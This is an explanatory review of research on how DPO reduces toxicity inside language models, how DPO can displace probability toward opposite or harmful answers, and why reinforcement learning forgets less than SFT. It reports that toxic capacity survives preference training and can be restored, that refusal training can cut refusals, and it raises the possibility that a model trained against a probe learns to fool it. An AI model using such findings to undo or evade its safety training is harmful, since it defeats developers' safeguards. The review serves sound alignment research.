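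## How preference training lowers toxicity inside the network

A toxicity score measures how often a model writes abuse, but not whether training has removed its ability to do so. To find out, several researchers have looked inside the network, mostly by comparing a base model with a copy trained with DPO. They found that DPO changes the weights very little. The components that promote swear words and insults barely change, but many small shifts across the network outweigh their effect.

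Because the change is so small, it might preserve a model's knowledge, as the ByteDance team hoped, but it also leaves the model's capacity for toxic output in place. None of these studies compares DPO with SFT on the same data, so they can't show that SFT would change a model more.

### How a feed-forward layer changes the next word

For each token it processes, a language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector matches, the more probable that token is as the next one.

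Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, treat the feed-forward network as a collection of neurons with two vectors each. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the current state $h$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the state. The layer's output is

$$\text{FF}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot h)$$

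The dot product $k_i \cdot h$ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the function $f$ turns it into the neuron's activation, $m_i$. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models compute the activation in a slightly more complicated way, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) shows that these models' layers still add up weighted value vectors.

A value vector therefore favours some tokens over others. If $u_w$ is the stored vector for token $w$, adding $m_i v_i$ to the final state multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by $\exp(m_i\, u_w \cdot v_i)$. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.35, the token becomes about twice as likely relative to a token that the vector doesn't affect. GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee and colleagues studied, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so nearly 100,000 value vectors can contribute to each prediction.

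### The logit lens

The logit lens compares the hidden state at layers before the last one with the vocabulary. It works fairly well on GPT-2 because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so the middle layers often hold a rough version of the final prediction. Comparing a single value vector with the vocabulary in the same way gives a list of the tokens it promotes.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method failed to give plausible predictions for two other models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, partly because models can represent the same feature differently at different layers. In the paper's example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21.

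Zheng and colleagues used the logit lens in their swear-word test of Mistral-Plus. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's real output, so the lens's weakness doesn't affect their final probabilities, but it makes their results for earlier layers less certain.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

To find where GPT-2 represents toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. They ran about 562,000 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, through the model and averaged the final-layer state over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly from these averages. Its weights form a vector, a direction in the model's internal state associated with toxic text.

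They then searched the feed-forward layers for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Using the logit lens, they found that many of these promote recognisable kinds of abusive language. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Such a match doesn't prove that the vectors cause toxic output, so the team subtracted them from the final state while GPT-2 generated text. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective API. The table also shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

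| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's vector | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract the layer 19 value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting one value vector lowered toxicity by a third, so these vectors do affect toxicity. The team chose the strength of each subtraction to roughly match DPO's perplexity, which makes the comparison with DPO reasonably fair.

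### What DPO changed

For the DPO run, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's most likely text, and the rejected one was text GPT-2 wrote while a second method used the probe to steer it toward toxicity. Unlike most pairs in HH-RLHF, these pairs differ mainly in toxicity. That may be why DPO cut toxicity by more than half here after only about 6,000 pairs.

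Preference training barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A vector can change by 14% of its length and still reach 0.99, but the team also reports an average norm difference below 0.00001 for nearly all parameters, which suggests a much smaller change.

The toxic value vectors hardly changed, but their neurons became less active on the test prompts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to small changes in earlier layers, which add up to an "offset" that moves the running state away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond.

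Most of the value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 moved in the opposite direction to this shift. This is because GPT-2's inactive neurons have slightly negative activations rather than zero, which reverses their value vectors' contributions. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves by 0.01 against the desired direction. Each neuron then adds 0.001 in the desired direction, and together they add 1. Many nearly inactive neurons can therefore move the state without a large change to any of them.

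The model's output also suggests that it learned to avoid toxic words more than it lost the ability to produce them. Before training, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. Afterwards it wrote "work", but the swear word was still its third most likely choice.

Lee and colleagues also used the logit lens on 295 prompts for which GPT-2's next word was a particular swear word, and found that DPO greatly reduced that word's probability. This result probably exaggerates DPO's effect, because they chose prompts on which the original model was sure to swear, and almost any change to the model would have lowered the average. Zheng and colleagues also used 295 prompts and cite Lee and colleagues for them, so they apparently tested Mistral on prompts selected for GPT-2. That selection doesn't favour either of the Mistral models they compared.

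### The citation in the Mistral-Plus paper

Zheng and colleagues cite this study by Lee and colleagues for their claim that fine-tuning makes toxic output more likely. The study doesn't support that claim, because Lee and colleagues trained no SFT model and their DPO run made GPT-2 less toxic.

The closest support is a remark that other researchers found as few as 100 fine-tuning examples can undo a model's safety training, but the Mistral base model had no safety training to undo. If anything, the study supports the other half of the ByteDance argument, since it shows that a preference loss lowered toxicity in a base model that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

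### Why a few toxic neurons are not enough

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later found the original explanation incomplete. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the toxicity pairs from the earlier study. To measure the effect of selected neurons, they used activation patching. In each base model, they set those neurons to their average activations after DPO, left the rest of the network alone, and measured toxicity again.

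Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe reproduced 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The earlier account, that DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, therefore leaves about three quarters of the reduction unexplained even in GPT-2, where it fits best.

The rest came from small shifts in activation throughout the feed-forward layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons began to push the state less toward toxicity (or more away from it), while the others did the reverse. The net effect was lower toxicity.

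Yang and colleagues divide the helpful neurons into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors point toward toxicity and raised the activations of those whose vectors point away. In Llama, each group makes up about a quarter of the helpful neurons. In GPT-2, where 87% of all neurons have negative activations, the two groups with negative activations make up 90% of the helpful neurons.

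Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is not very surprising, because the four groups include every neuron whose shift reduced the push toward toxicity. Patching them leaves out the half of the network that worked against the goal, which is probably why it could outperform DPO. The experiment does confirm that the probe's direction affects output. When the team patched that half instead, toxicity rose in every model.

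### Reproducing the effect without training

A more demanding test used no information from the DPO models. While the base models generated text, Yang and colleagues lowered the activations of neurons that point toward toxicity by 1% and raised those of neurons that point away from it by 1%. They adjusted only the 55% of neurons in each group that ranked highest by similarity to the probe. The table gives toxicity scores from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, for this test and the patching experiments.

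| Model | Base | DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

Editing matched DPO on Llama and beat it on the other three models, though only narrowly on GPT-2. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the team predicted from the base model alone which way each neuron should move. They got fairly similar results when they replaced the probe with the difference between the average vectors of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "peace".

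One drawback of editing is that the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the real text than they did after DPO. On Llama, the overlap score was 0.225 for the base model, 0.221 after DPO and 0.196 after editing.

The analysis also assumes that toxicity lies along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, roughly for curses, insults and sexual language, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed toward at least one and away from another. Such vectors don't fit cleanly into the four groups, so the groups may be partly a product of assuming a single direction.

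### What a small change preserves

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spread out. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning, which usually has no such penalty, may allow larger changes concentrated in a few layers. If so, preference training from a base model should preserve knowledge better than SFT. But neither team trained an SFT model to test this, and a low learning rate or a short training run could also keep weights close to their original values.

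Preference training changed the weights only slightly, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 7% in GPT-2, 28% in Mistral and 72% in Gemma, and more than doubled it in Llama, from about 7 to almost 15. I converted these figures from the logarithms that Yang and colleagues report, which make the increases look smaller. The Gemma figures are suspect, because its base perplexity of about 100 is far worse than that of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Perplexity rose even though the team had tuned the KL penalty to hold it steady.

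One possible reason is that GPT-2 wrote the training pairs, so it was learning from its own text while the other models were learning to prefer a weaker model's text. Editing the activations left Llama's perplexity at about 7, so lower toxicity doesn't require this damage.

Perplexity can rise because a model's style has changed, not only because it has forgotten facts, and neither study ran a knowledge test such as MMLU. A small change in the weights could plausibly explain why Mistral-Plus kept its scores, but these experiments don't confirm it, and they used DPO, while Mistral-Plus used PPO.

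There is stronger evidence that the capacity for toxicity survives preference training. Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's original level of toxicity without retraining it, and Yang and colleagues describe harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" after DPO. Suppressed behaviour can return when something disrupts the suppression. This may help explain why several chat models became more toxic after fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset, although imitating the dataset's answers could also have caused the increase.

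### Choosing pairs with a probe

A probe can also help with the training itself. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma 3 1B, before any assistant training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They used the least toxic reply as the chosen answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. In one run a text classifier scored the replies for toxicity, and in the others one or ten probes scored the model's internal state at layer 20.

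Before training, 23% of the model's replies to 100 held-out comments were toxic. DPO lowered this to 11% with the classifier, 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 in all three cases. The difference between 11% and 14% is only three replies, and each method was run only once. The fall from 23% is more convincing because all three runs show it.

Training against a detector could teach a model to fool the detector while behaving as before. To test for this, Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on the finished models and measured how often a probe scored a toxic reply above a non-toxic one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 93% after training with one probe and 99% with ten, but 77% with the classifier, so toxicity evidently remained easy to detect inside the models trained with probes. The researchers say they can't tell whether these models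 have lost their toxic processing or still have it and merely write politer replies.

They also ran SFT on the toxic comments to imitate training on unfiltered web data. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%, or to 35% with a penalty based on the probe's score. The models imitated their training data, as they did in the SFT experiments on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 34, slightly better than after DPO, so the study gives no evidence that SFT did more damage to general language ability. The comparison shows little else, because the two methods used such different training text.

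### When both answers become less likely

DPO can also move a model in the wrong direction. Its loss can keep improving while both answers in a pair become less likely, in which case some third answer must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". This is harmless if the third answer means the same as the chosen one, but not if it means the opposite.

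They showed the effect in a deliberately simple setting. A model read a statement and answered in one word whether it agreed, and they used DPO to train it on one statement with one pair of answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

The reversal didn't last. After 5 of the 100 training steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25, almost all of the gain had gone to variants of "no", such as the lower-case word. The example shows that DPO can briefly teach the opposite of the preference in the training pair, but it is little evidence of how a long run turns out.

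The explanation lies in the stored token vectors. Early in training on a single pair, a third token $z$ gains log-probability at a rate that depends on

$$u_z \cdot (u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})$$

Subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they share. Suppose the first number in each vector measures how negative a word is and the second measures some other trait. The preferred training answer is "No", at (2, 1), and the rejected one is "Never", at (3, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2). The dot product of this difference with "Yes", at (−2, 1), is 4, and with "Not", at (2, 0), it is −2. Training favours "Yes", even though both answers are negative, because the rejected one is more negative.

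Skipping SFT didn't prevent displacement. When Razin and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the chosen word still lost probability in all six reported combinations of model and word pair. A word with the opposite meaning gained noticeably in only one combination, compared with three after SFT. This slightly favours skipping SFT, but their SFT data had taught the models to answer with words such as "Maybe" and "Never", which may have made the models more likely to produce them.

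### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The effect matters more for safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench. A refusal counted as better than a harmful answer, and if both were refusals or both were harmful, a reward model chose the better one. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

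One pass of DPO lowered Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out requests were similar. The team trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. When a training pair contained two similar refusals, lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other, and harmful answers became more likely.

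As a remedy, Razin and colleagues propose removing pairs whose answers are too similar from the model's point of view. They add up the model's final states over all the tokens of each answer, giving $H_w$ for the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. The score is zero if the summed hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers are identical, and strongly negative if they have nothing in common. On general chat data, training on sets of pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the sets with the lowest scores raised it. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict these changes.

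The team adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, which is fewer than 20 pairs by the paper's figures. DPO on this set raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, but the benefit disappeared when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. The remedy therefore discards most of the data, at least when a model wrote both answers itself.

Two alternatives also prevented the drop. One added an SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, although this raised refusals less than filtering did. Imitating good answers therefore protected the model from a side effect of preference training, which is some evidence against the view that SFT is the harmful stage. The other used pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, written by a variety of models and labelled by people. That run used a fifth of the learning rate, so better pairs may not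 fully explain the result.

Displacement could also have contributed to the fall in safety after DPO in the Tülu models, although Razin and colleagues did not test those models. PPO should be less prone to displacement. If probability moved from refusals to harmful answers, the model would start writing them during training, and a good reward model would give them low scores. DPO on stored pairs lacks this check because it does not score the answers the model writes during training.

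## Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning

PPO trains a model on scored answers that it has just written, while SFT and the usual form of DPO train it on stored answers. Since 2025, several research groups have found that models usually keep more of their other abilities when they learn a new task from their own scored answers than when they learn it by copying answers from elsewhere.

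These results support the part of the ByteDance claim about knowledge well, since ByteDance used PPO. They don't extend easily to DPO on stored preference pairs, because a similar method behaved like SFT in the most direct test. Most of the experiments also rewarded correct answers to checkable questions, so the results may not hold for a reward model that judges harm.

### Old skills after learning a new one

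In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the assistant Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulator. For Qwen, reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The team kept only solutions with the right final answer.

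A method can seem to preserve old skills only because it has taught the model very little. To account for this, the team trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They then compared each method's best old-skill scores at the same level of new skill. For the language models, the old skills included MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, instruction-following and programming.

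As accuracy on the new task rose, old-skill scores stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a large loss of old skills. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old skills at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off under SFT in chemistry.

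Answer format could also explain part of this loss. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the similarities between paragraphs' representations did not change, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT's effects therefore went beyond answer format, though a changed representation doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge.

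### Distance from the starting model

The researchers looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$. The direction is the reverse of the one in the usual RLHF penalty, which averages over the trained model's answers. Surprisingly, the measure uses no data from the old tasks.

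Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the team did most of this work on a tiny image network. The network's old task was to recognise items of clothing, and its new task was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" are all correct for a picture of a 4. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted reinforcement learning and two versions of SFT with different labels. In the language models, it explained 71%.

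In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some models changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The tiny weight changes that Lee and colleagues found after DPO are therefore weak evidence that DPO preserves knowledge.

### How sampling keeps a model close to its start

The explanation depends on a task having more than one correct answer. Suppose a prompt has three correct answers, A, B and C, and one wrong answer, D. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.50.

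In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Out of 100, about 40 will be A, 8 will be B, 2 will be C and 50 will be D. A, B and C earn a reward, and training makes each more likely roughly in proportion to how often it appeared, so A gains the most. Repeating the process moves almost all of D's probability to answers the model already favoured. In the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, A, B and C keep their original ratio of 20 to 4 to 1.

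In SFT, the answer comes from the dataset rather than from the model. If the dataset contains C, training raises the probability of C from 2% to nearly 100% and lowers the probabilities of A and B, although they are also correct. The table compares the two outcomes when both models reach 99% accuracy.

| Answer | Start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 0.792 | 0.01 |
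| B (correct) | 0.08 | 0.158 | 0.01 |
| C (correct) | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.97 |
| D (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 1.61 | 3.52 |

SFT on C moves the model more than twice as far from its starting point for the same accuracy. If the dataset had contained A instead, the divergence would have been only 1.78. SFT can therefore stay close to the starting model, but only if the dataset happens to contain answers the model was already likely to give.

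Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under simplifying assumptions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting model. Neural networks don't meet those assumptions exactly, so in practice the training only tends toward that model.

Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on the training answers than on the loss. In the image task, the team calculated which correct labels would change the network least. In the example above, these would be A, B and C in their original ratio. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other experiment, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off between new and old skill as that model. Both results count against the idea that the SFT loss destroys knowledge whatever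 the data.

### Whether DPO should share the benefit

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way, because it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two features by training the chemistry model with four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
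| Stored answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss that, like DPO, raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one, behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore came from on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained, and not from learning what to avoid.

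This result suggests that DPO on a stored dataset such as HH-RLHF should cause an amount of forgetting closer to SFT's than to PPO's. That would fit the large drop in MMLU scores that Thakkar and colleagues measured after DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. But the team tested SimPO, not DPO, and SimPO lacks the reference model that DPO uses to keep the trained model near its starting point. DPO might therefore cause somewhat less forgetting, especially at the low learning rates that developers often use for it.

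### How fresh the answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering MMLU questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. For SFT, they used only the correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

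Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop means that the other scores rose. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare answers within a group.

| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
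| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Across the six comparisons, the drop averages 25 points for SFT and half a point for GRPO. The methods aren't perfectly matched on IFEval, where SFT learned more, but GRPO learned more in three of the other four comparisons. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT but also left the model worse at the new task.

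Some of the loss probably reflects changed behavior rather than forgotten knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, a number-puzzle task, while it was 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT model may have started treating ordinary requests as number puzzles, which would lower many other scores without erasing any facts.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models on IFEval. The timing of the sampling mattered more. Chen and colleagues found that the model still forgot a lot when they ran SFT on correct answers the starting model had written once, in advance, but forgot little or nothing when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This version of SFT protected old skills nearly as well as reinforcement learning did.

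The failure of training on answers the model wrote in advance is hard to explain with the account in *RL's Razor*, because a model's own correct answers should be close to the ideal training data. The likely reason is overfitting, since the team sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on them repeatedly. For Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, this training moved the model about ten times as far in KL divergence as GRPO did.

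KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in this study, with a correlation of 0.52. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence of 9.2 but a smaller drop of 11.9 points. The overall correlation combines tasks whose divergences differ more than tenfold, so it may understate how well KL divergence predicts forgetting within one task.

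### When the new behaviour is far away

SFT and reinforcement learning can each be written as minimising a KL divergence between the model and a target, but in opposite directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT's direction uses samples from the target, while reinforcement learning's uses samples from the model. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves. When the starting model had one cluster of behaviour, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. When it had separate clusters for old and new behaviour, reinforcement learning moved the new cluster and left the old one mostly intact, while SFT drew probability from both.

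Models trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget as the target moved further from their starting behaviour. This matters for the ByteDance claim, because turning a base model into an assistant may be a bigger change than teaching an assistant to solve number puzzles. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* started its language experiments from a base model.

In the simplified theoretical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new examples alone eventually reduces the weight on the old behaviour to zero, and mixing in old examples prevents this. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, but its target in this model already includes it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the comparison between the two methods therefore depends on their targets as well as their objectives.

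### Confirmations and limits from 2026

Other experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics moved a small Qwen model furthest from its starting point and lowered its scores on other reasoning tests the most, while GRPO largely preserved those scores. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models could learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting, and that the forgetting returned when SFT was used instead.

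The KL explanation has less support than the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but KL divergence alone didn't fully predict the forgetting. The study suggests that reinforcement learning better preserves the groups of components that carry out old tasks.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because the models' pretraining may have included similar tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence. Its average score on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and to 44.9% with SFT. The drop with GRPO was less than half as large, but a loss of about six points is still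 considerable.

Adding the usual KL penalty didn't reliably help. Luo and colleagues attribute this to measuring the penalty on prompts from the new task, when forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old ones. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to 100 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. At 0.02 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore too loose to predict much in practice, but it shows why staying close on new prompts may not be enough. OpenAI's failure to restore GPT-3's reading scores with a stronger KL penalty fits this explanation.

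A model can even forget parts of the task it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems and found that a model learned to solve some but lost the ability to solve others. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell, a loss that a single accuracy score may not show.

### Giving supervised training the same protection

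If the source of the answers is the main problem, SFT should improve when its data stay closer to what the model would write. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an example answer in the prompt of one copy of the model, which acts as a teacher. Another copy writes an answer without the example in its prompt and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. This resembles Anthropic's context distillation, except that the model learns on text it has just written. The method taught new tasks better than SFT and caused much less forgetting, without a reward.

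*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to limit how far each update moves the model on prompts from earlier tasks. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) keeps the stored answers but trains toward a moving intermediate target, so that no single round changes the model too much.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied the idea to harmlessness. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a safety instruction in its prompt. The model being trained writes its own answers to harmful and harmless requests and learns from the teacher at every token. In tests on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT on safe answers the model had written in advance. The largest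 gain was 8.85 points, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The teacher and the original model disagreed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model begins to comply or refuse. SFT gives every token the same weight, so much of its training goes into wording that has little to do with safety. However, the new method changed both the source of the text and the loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from on-policy data. Training also started from finished reasoning models, not base models.

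### SFT and DPO in sequence

Forgetting can also occur between the two stages of the usual pipeline. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that training on one objective after the other can leave a model short of the best compromise between them, however long each stage runs. Their proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. They studied SFT followed by DPO only through experiments.

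The proof uses a model with a single parameter, $\theta$, and two losses:

$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\right), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}} = \log\left(1+e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

DPO lowers its loss by reducing $\theta$, and SFT lowers its loss by raising it. With equal weights, the best compromise is $\theta=-5$, where each loss is about 2.58. If DPO goes first, it pushes $\theta$ far below $-5$, and SFT then raises it to zero or above. At zero, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, so the average is 2.85, and it increases as $\theta$ rises. Longer training doesn't help, because the last stage minimizes only its own loss. The theorem shows that such a conflict can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary datasets conflict this badly.

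To remedy this, Fernando and colleagues alternate between the two objectives. Each step of their method, ALRIGHT, is a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gap shrinks towards zero with longer training. A variant, MAXRIGHT, instead picks the objective whose weighted distance from its own best value is currently larger.

SFT used GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions, and DPO used a version of HH-RLHF. On Pythia-1B, sequential training favoured whichever objective came last, even when only one pass of SFT followed five of DPO. Alternating between the two gave a better balance and took little extra time, whereas computing both losses at every step took up to 53% longer. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, where sequential training ran SFT first. Win rates come from GPT-4 Turbo, which compared the models' answers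 with the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. Each cell gives results for $\lambda$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or the matching split of sequential training.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

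In the paper's own figures, the alternating methods don't consistently beat the others on MMLU, although the paper reports that they do. MAXRIGHT is behind sequential training at $\lambda=0.25$, and ALRIGHT is slightly behind at 0.5. The gain in win rate is much clearer. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." The other models gave fuller answers, closer in style to GPT-4's. DPO had apparently eroded something useful the model had learned from SFT, so DPO can cause forgetting too.

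### From correct answers to judgements of harm

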